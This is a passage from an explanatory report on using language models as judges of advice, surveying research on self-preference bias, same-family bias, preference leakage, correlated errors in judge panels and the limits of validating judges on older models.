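This method cannot separate legitimate from harmful self-preference in Joyce's dilemma, because it requires knowing which reply is worse. Chen and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to subjective tasks, partly because such tasks contain facts that a judge can check. If a model invents a child-care subsidy in its reply and still prefers that reply, the preference is plainly harmful. But which reply is wiser depends only in small part on such facts. Roytburg and colleagues' control has the same problem, because someone would have to decide which replies are equally unwise.

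### Three possible causes

One explanation is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked three models to pick out their own news summaries from those of other models and people. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at this, and the better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The same correlation held for versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove recognition causes the preference.

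Later evidence is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) counted how often judges wrongly passed code on tests that it failed. When nine judges recognised code as their own, they made this mistake 1.88 times as often as for unrelated models. When they didn't recognise their own code, the ratio was 0.72, so they were stricter with it than with other models' code. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' inferior summaries. The preference that Panickssery and colleagues linked to recognition may therefore have been mostly legitimate.

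Another explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and text it finds probable has low perplexity. Its own answers tend to be probable. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as effectively equating quality with this probability. Ansari and colleagues report that Koki Wataoka and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 and found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. A judge with this bias would favour predictable text from any writer, whether or not it recognised its own.

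Pombal and colleagues tested whether predictability fully explains judges' bias towards their own answers by comparing answers that a judge found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, judges still wrongly passed their own code 1.48 times as often as other models' code, so predictability doesn't explain all of the bias on code. On medical conversations the ratio was only 1.03, but these nine judges had shown little self-preference there to begin with, so that result is weak evidence either way.

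The third possibility is that the judge repeats the errors in its answer. A model that overlooked the children's mother when advising Joyce may overlook her again when grading the reply, and rate it as complete. It would miss the same gap in anyone else's reply. Roytburg and colleagues tested a version of this by using only rival answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's own. Their conclusions held, though with less precision, so sharing a wrong result does not explain the self-preference that remained.

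The causes call for different remedies. Having a third model paraphrase every reply might hide familiar wording, but the paraphrase would still leave out the mother. Catching that omission requires a judge that doesn't make the same mistake.

They also help explain why Ansari and colleagues found a large bias and Roytburg and colleagues a small one. Answer Rank Bias includes every reason a judge might rate its own work differently from outsiders, from recognised style to shared errors and tastes. Roytburg and colleagues subtract the errors the judge would also make on someone else's answer, so their figure is the better estimate of favouritism towards the author. A developer who wants to know how far off a candidate's score is needs Answer Rank Bias, because shared errors inflate the score too.

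### Do more capable models judge themselves more fairly?

Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference was stronger in more capable models when they tested them on mathematics and factual questions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026), a wider comparison, found no such pattern. The researchers collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point.

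Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one. It saw the pair in both orders, and the choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline from the rate of these choices. The baseline was how often the model consistently picked a given answer when it had written neither.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%. Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

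Capability did not predict whether a model favoured its own answers or those of others. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the gap in quality was large. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between. The quality of a model's own answers did not predict its bias either. A developer therefore can't assume that the strongest available model will judge its rivals any more or less fairly than a weaker one would.

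The sizes of these biases are less certain than the lack of a pattern. If LongCat writes long answers and also favours long answers from other models, it will choose its own more often than the baseline, which will look like self-preference. The method also relies on two model judges to decide which answers are equal, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. On deliberately difficult cases, the two judges' decisions matched those of three human experts 80% of the time.

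### Hidden names and false labels

Hiding the models' names barely affected self-preference in the medical results. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with the model's name above each answer, average bias fell only from 1.24 places to 1.15, so evaluators can't rely on hiding names to prevent self-preference.

Telling a judge that it wrote something has a larger effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues separated authorship from writing style in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) by having judges grade selections of story ideas instead of prose. Ten models each picked 20 ideas from the same list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The ideas were fixed sentences about events, characters, settings and style, so no model's own wording appeared in its selection. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such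 as originality and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

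Next, the researchers labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as the judge's own, while its true author made no significant difference. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

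The effect also appeared in prose. On research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style, the label "your own" added about 0.2 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility, so generosity alone doesn't explain the effect.

These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where naming the models that wrote the answers slightly reduced the bias, but the labels were different. A judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" can recognise the answer as its own only if it can identify itself as GPT-5.6 Sol. The name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several companies' judges and "Gemini" lowered them. The label "Your own selection" explicitly marks the answer as the judge's own without naming a company.

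The distinction matters when a developer asks a chatbot to advise Joyce and then to grade that advice in the same conversation, because the context shows that the advice is the judge's own. Pasting the advice into a new conversation without attribution removes that cue, but the style and the shared errors remain.

### What rubrics change

A rubric might leave less room for favouritism because the judge has to answer specific questions. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models judge their own and each other's answers against yes-or-no criteria. On instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas, 11 of the 12 wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. Self-preference was much weaker with yes-or-no criteria than with pairwise comparison, and about the same as when the judge gave one overall mark.

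The bias was stronger on code. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, but it wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. A strong coding model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers compared cases of similar difficulty. The ratio was lower but still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

The closest material to advice was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 criteria written by people. The majority vote of five judges served as the correct verdict. Six of the 12 judges were clearly more lenient with their own answers, four were clearly stricter and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, which could reorder two closely matched candidates.

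Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and about when to send someone for emergency care than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger when a criterion described a fault. A judge might therefore be more biased when grading its own reply on whether it "dismisses the son's wishes" than on whether it "mentions the cost of child care". Many criteria for wisdom are closer to the first of these examples.

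In Pombal and colleagues' tests with checkable instructions, dropping criteria on which the judges disagreed reduced the bias. For wisdom, this might leave only the parts that are easy to check, which is also the drawback of rewording disputed criteria.

Broad criteria seem to reduce this bias very little. For 100 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria, which included accuracy and completeness, and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The bias was 1.26 places, compared with 1.22 in the main experiment. The judges had always been free to rank the answers without following their scores, so this result doesn't show whether a rubric that determines the ranking would reduce the bias.

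Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. In four models with a strong preference for their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, while the bias of the other three fell by less than 20% on average.

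A developer with several judges can discard each judge's ratings of its own replies, as Badawi and colleagues did in their mental-health study. This can introduce a smaller error if the judges differ in strictness. Suppose Model B from the first example is one of four judges and rates other models' replies 0.9 points lower than the other judges do. This lowers every other model's average score by about 0.2 points (0.9 / 4), but not B's own, because the developer has discarded B's ratings of itself. The developer can remove this advantage by subtracting each judge's general generosity from its ratings before averaging them.

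## Do judges favour related models, and do mixed panels solve this?

Discarding a judge's ratings of its own replies still leaves its ratings of close relatives' replies. A developer who stops Claude Opus 5 from grading its own reply to Joyce may still let Claude Sonnet 5 grade it. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the two judges from each family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did. One of the two had written the answer, so the researchers don't claim to have separated family preference from self-preference. But the study's averages imply that the siblings, which hadn't written the answers, still favoured them by about 1.2 places, compared with about 1.4 for the writers.

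Same-family bias is a judge's tendency to overrate models from its own developer or line of training. A model can be related to a judge because the same company built both, or because it was trained on text the judge wrote. Judges also seem to favour models that make the same mistakes they do, even when the two have no known connection.

### The same developer

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured same-family bias in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, four model families that anyone can download. Each family answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

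Awuni and colleagues tested for family bias by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge, as in the tests of self-preference. This separates bias from quality, since a judge might pick its own family's answers more often than other families' because they are better. In the table, a tie or a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answers | Wins when its own family judges | Wins when the other three judge | Same-family bias | Result of the obvious test |
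|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |

The obvious test makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi wrote the worst. With the better comparison, their biases are equal. The average bias across the four families is 6.7 points.

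The bias did not shrink when the researchers controlled for the estimated quality of the answers, their length and how similar their style was to the judge's. It also held when they controlled for human verdicts, using 248 comparisons on which two raters had agreed. The raters agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they saw, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

Awuni and colleagues then added token likelihood, a measure of how predictable each answer was to the judge, to their analysis. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to the tokens in their relatives' answers as to those in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%, so the judges may have favoured their relatives largely because the text was familiar. The researchers don't treat the 61% as a causal share, since something else could make a judge both predict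 an answer more easily and prefer it. Testing whether predictability causes the preference would require an experiment that changes how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same.

These older judges also had severe position bias, and 55% of the pairs changed winner when the answers swapped places. Such pairs count as ties and can't show favouritism, so the 6.7-point figure may be too low. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the bias was 21 points, but those pairs are not a representative sample.

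The bias changed results. When one judge on a panel was related to one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family.

### Training on the judge's writing

Developers often train a new model, the student, partly on answers that another model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that when that other model or a related model is the judge, the judge tends to overrate the student because the student has picked up traits that the judge favours.

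In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies against one another.

The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under the rival's teacher. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that. The same is true of Gemini's student, so the leakage score is 20%. The actual score for this pair was 23.6%. If the students were evenly matched, that would mean each won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did.

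The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Because the score only measures differences between the two judges, the near-zero result could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama were both fair or that they had similar preferences.

The researchers repeated the experiment for GPT-4o and Gemini with more distant relationships between each judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

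| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |

In the second row, a judge's preferences weakened little after passing through two rounds of training. The score also rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and there was no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

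The judges mostly did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their students' answers. Yet a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had inherited something recognisable. Part of it was style, since the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style.

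Paraphrasing didn't help in a separate test on comparisons that people had already judged. The researchers measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without correction and 18.7 with paraphrasing. Adjusting the judge's verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3.

Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on tasks such as writing, where several different answers can be good. Advice to Joyce is like writing in this respect. Most developers do not disclose what they trained their models on, so anyone choosing an outside judge for the two replies would find it hard to rule out leakage.

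### Similar mistakes without a known connection

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but replaces chance agreement with the agreement expected from the models' accuracy, so two accurate models don't count as similar just because both are usually right.

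Observed agreement is how often two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as these two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose the questions have ten options and each model gives the right one a probability of 0.7 on average. Expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for the right option plus 0.3 × 0.3 / 9 for the wrong ones, or 0.5. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing, a difference that a simple count of shared failures would miss.

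Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge passed more answers from models similar to it. Part of the reason is that accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 10 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

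The result is only a correlation. As with self-preference, shared errors may explain part of it, since a judge accepts mistakes it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, and showed how such errors distort the results. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

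Shared mistakes are common even among models from different companies. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers know of no published connection between them. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points among these 71 models, and by about 7 in a larger set of 349.

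Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for developer and size. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. Judges chosen by taking the most capable model from each of several companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

### Panels and the effective number of judges

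The usual remedy for same-family bias is a panel of judges from different families. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when GPT-4 was the default judge, and tested a panel of three smaller models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with people at a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4, and cost less than a seventh as much. It also treated the candidate models more evenly. On a harder set of questions, its errors in estimating their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, one of its members.

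The factual questions were an easy test for a panel, since the judges only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference. GPT-4 did badly partly because it used outside knowledge, and prompting it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.73.

A panel improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a panel has n judges, each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then:

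variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The first term in the square brackets comes from each judge's own errors, and the second from pairs of judges that err together. For m independent judges, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

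Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 independent judges. A tenth judge raises this to only 1.82, and a thousand would count as just under 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. If the correlation were 0.1, the same nine judges would count as 5.

The effective number describes the noise in an average, so it doesn't show how accurate the panel is. Nine careless judges with unrelated errors have an effective number of 9 and may still be wrong more often than one good judge.

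### How correlated are judges' errors?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. Given the models' individual error rates, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

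Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges, including newer ones, on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors were the most strongly correlated of any panel in the study. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports results for 21 judge configurations that checked labels for products in online shops.

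| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Running one judge several times is a poor substitute for a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated runs of the same model. At a correlation of 0.95, five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges.

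Mixing model families helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models on RewardBench. In *SynthAVE*, however, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

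Mixing strong and weak judges produced more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the leading models and the small open ones, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

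The result was different on a set of comparisons about the safety of answers. The same three leading judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68%. A majority can do worse than its average member when two judges share a mistake and outvote the third. The panel of strong and weak judges was also right 71% of the time.

A panel also does not always beat its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models gave the right answer to 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median of its judges' scores and found no panel that clearly beat the best single judge. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat all of its members. To identify the best judge, a developer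 needs cases with known answers, or anchor ratings when the task is advice. A developer who has neither may still be better off with a panel than with a judge picked at random.

None of these studies measured error correlations on advice. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a CV too low, every model appears to rate it too high.

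In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that their 32 judges counted as only about two by the formula above. They also used a broader measure that compared the judges' labels with the full spread of human opinion. On one task, this measure gave the panel an effective size of 4.2 when they used labels from 100 people for each item, but 3.4 when they used only five of those labels. Anchor ratings for wisdom usually come from a few people, so they would make model judges look more alike than they are.

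Correlated errors also make results look more certain than they are when each verdict is counted as a separate observation. Ten judges comparing two candidates on 100 questions would then give 1,000 observations. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, counting this way made one side look significantly better, but a test that counted each question once did not.

### What a panel can remove

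Suppose four judges from different model families score the questioning reply to Joyce, which deserves a 4.5 on the Berlin scale. One judge is related to the model that wrote the reply and adds 0.8 points. All four also add 0.6 points for careful, balanced wording. The panel's average is 5.3, because averaging reduces the related judge's 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the shared 0.6 unchanged.

The panel has reduced the related judge's favouritism from 0.8 points to 0.2. Dropping that judge would remove the remaining 0.2 but still leave the score at 5.1. Adding judges from other families would not lower the score further if they favoured the same wording.

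The effective number may not reveal a shared bias, because the correlation between judges' errors stays the same if every judge adds 0.6 points to every reply's score. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic generally agreed well with doctors about hospital diagnoses but was consistently stricter. The researchers needed 300 scores from the doctors to correct this. Adding a fourth model with the same tendency would not have helped.

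A bias that affects only some replies does more damage than one that affects all of them equally, because it changes their ranking. *CARE* (2026) offers a statistical method that looks for hidden factors influencing all the judges, such as length or formality, and tries to separate them from quality. With advice, it is often unclear whether a factor is a bias or part of quality. If every judge rewards a reply for admitting uncertainty, they may share a bias or may be judging one of the Berlin criteria correctly, and only people's ratings of the same replies can help settle which.

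A developer can at least avoid paying for judges that make nearly the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li took panels of the most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with judges that were less accurate individually but made different mistakes. The new panels were more accurate by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

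### When every judge agrees

Suppose nine judges all prefer the questioning reply to the firm one. If each were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong about once in 50,000 cases. Kohli's nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli could identify these errors because 100 people had labelled every item.

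For Joyce's question there is no such label, and there are good reasons to expect the models to share preferences. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, and many learn from one another's answers. Their developers also train them towards replies that people rate highly, which could teach them all that good advice acknowledges feelings, asks questions and avoids telling a grandmother where to live. Nine models would then choose the questioning reply because they had learned the same convention. They might be right, but their agreement would be little better evidence than one model's verdict. In a community where people expect grandparents to move in and help, experienced advisers might find the questioning reply evasive.

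Human raters also share conventions, so their judgments are not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels count as four to six independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models provided. This estimate treats the labellers as interchangeable, so we can infer little from it about how much a deliberately varied group of people would add when rating wisdom.

A developer who saves money by sending human raters only the cases where the judges disagree would miss the errors that all the judges share. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this for factual claims by estimating when judges are likely to miss the same errors and checking risky approvals against evidence. For advice, the nearest equivalent is to have human raters assess the wisdom of the advice in a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, without seeing the verdicts. If the raters disagree with 9 of 100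 verdicts, the developer can estimate that people would reject about 5% to 16% of unanimous verdicts on similar questions.

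## Can a judge assess advice better than it could give itself?

A panel can't supply an insight that all its members lack, so the value of any judge depends partly on whether it can recognise good advice it would not have given.

There is a good case that a judge can. Checking a completed sudoku is much faster than solving one, and some faults in advice are also easy to check. If a reply to Joyce has a budget that doesn't add up, or tells her to run her shop full time from her son's house in another city, a judge can find the fault without knowing what she ought to do. A judge can also learn from good replies. A model that never thought of the children's mother will read about her in the questioning reply, and can then notice that the firm reply left her out.

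But noticing a consideration is easier than deciding how much it matters. In the dilemma, Joyce only hears about her son's situation, and nobody asks her to come. An experienced adviser might say in three sentences that her son hasn't asked for help, so she should ring him and decide nothing until she has. A judge that values planning could understand this and still mark the reply down for lacking a budget or list of steps. To rate the reply properly, the judge would have to recognise that planning is premature until Joyce has called, and a model that recognised this would probably have written a similar reply itself. And if both replies miss something important, the judge can't learn of it from either.

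*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's preferences with those of ten clinical psychologists and ten dietitians, using 25 questions from each field. GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 64% of the time and with the dietitians 68%; chance agreement would be 50%. The researchers argue that clinical judgment combines evidence, pattern recognition and "practice wisdom", and that people without it may miss a reply's errors. The percentages alone don't show why GPT-4 disagreed, since experts also disagree with one another. Questions with right answers allow a clearer test, because a researcher can check whether the judge can answer them itself.

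### Questions the judge could not answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues ran this test in *No Free Labels* (2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

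Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise task, the judge compared a right answer with a wrong one, in both orders. It had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between the judge and the human markers.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
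|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

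On questions they had got wrong, GPT-4o and Llama still showed agreement well above zero, so they could sometimes recognise a right answer they had failed to produce, but Phi-4 could not. Agreement for all five models was much lower on these questions than on the ones they had answered correctly.

Giving the judges a human-written answer restored most of the agreement, which suggests that they could compare answers well enough and mainly lacked the right one. Giving them their own answers didn't help on these questions, since a judge that uses its own wrong answer as a reference will tend to repeat the mistake. Zheng and colleagues did improve GPT-4's marking by giving it its own solutions, but GPT-4 could already solve most of those problems.

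The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa for marking single answers was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer as the reference and 0.69 with a person's. When the reference had been edited to contain a subtle mistake, kappa fell to 0.21, lower than with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check model-written references instead of writing their own. The checking is necessary because 15 of the 40 answers that GPT-4 had supplied as references for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

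The reference settles which answer is right in finance, but for Joyce even the ideal response that Berlin raters agree on is only an opinion. If the people who wrote that response assumed that her son had asked her to come, the three-sentence reply would look incomplete, and the reference would mislead the judge as the edited references did.

The judge also has to be able to use the reference. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis in its prompt and still overrated weak reasoning. It may have lacked the expertise to apply the analysis, since three other models scored only 70 to 74 points on the exam's multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90.

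### The story-rating audit

A judge that seemed to do a task well can also fail at it when it assesses newer models. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, an audit from September 2026, tested this with short stories, which, like advice, have no answer key.

The researchers began with 97 stories, written by humans and by models from 2023, that people had already rated for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The stories varied enough in quality for the raters to agree well (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.72). The researchers used a fifth of the stories as prompt examples and the rest to compare versions of Llama and Qwen as judges. For each of the five traits, they kept the version that agreed best with the raters. The combined judge had a rank correlation of 0.646 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.51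 for an earlier judge based on GPT-4o.

They then gave it 60 new pairs of stories, each pair written from the same premise, such as a dragon that kidnaps a maid instead of a princess. One story came from a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and the other from a model that doesn't. Seven students of English and psychology read the pairs without knowing which model wrote which story. For each pair, they chose the better story on each of the five qualities and overall.

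| Reasoning model and its rival | Readers' overall votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 59 of 60 |

The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while the readers barely agreed with one another. Their average alpha was 0.07, and two readers chose the same story 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 37% of pairs and another in 80%.

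The gap between 55% and 59 of 60 overstates the judge's error, because the first figure is a share of readers' votes and the second is a count of pairs. If every GPT-5 story were slightly better, so that 60% of readers would prefer it, a perfect judge would still choose GPT-5 every time. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of error, because the judge chose the model with reasoning in 19 of 20 pairs, while readers leaned towards the one without it, though not by enough to rule out an even split.

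The cause is unclear. The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70), and reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. But readers also tended to favour the reasoning model more when its sentences were shorter than the other model's, so they may partly share the judge's preference. Sentence length also can't explain the DeepSeek result, because the sentences in those pairs were about equally long. Familiarity is an unlikely explanation, since the reasoning models' stories were harder for Llama 3.1 70B, which supplied much of the judge, to predict.

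All five versions of the judge preferred the reasoning model, in 78% to 96% of comparisons on single qualities, so comparing the versions with one another would have raised no concern. The audit had only seven readers, all from one university, and they could not call a tie, so those with no preference may have voted at random. The 0.646 was also somewhat inflated, because the researchers calculated it on the same stories they had used to choose the judge.

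### Why validation on older models may not carry over

Good texts are harder to judge partly because they differ less in quality. Suppose the quality of a set of older replies has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1.2. The judge's scores then correlate with quality at 1 / √(1² + 1.2²), or 0.64. If the quality of newer replies has a standard deviation of only 0.3 and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.3 / √(0.3² + 1.2²), or 0.24, so the same judge is much less useful for telling the newer replies apart.

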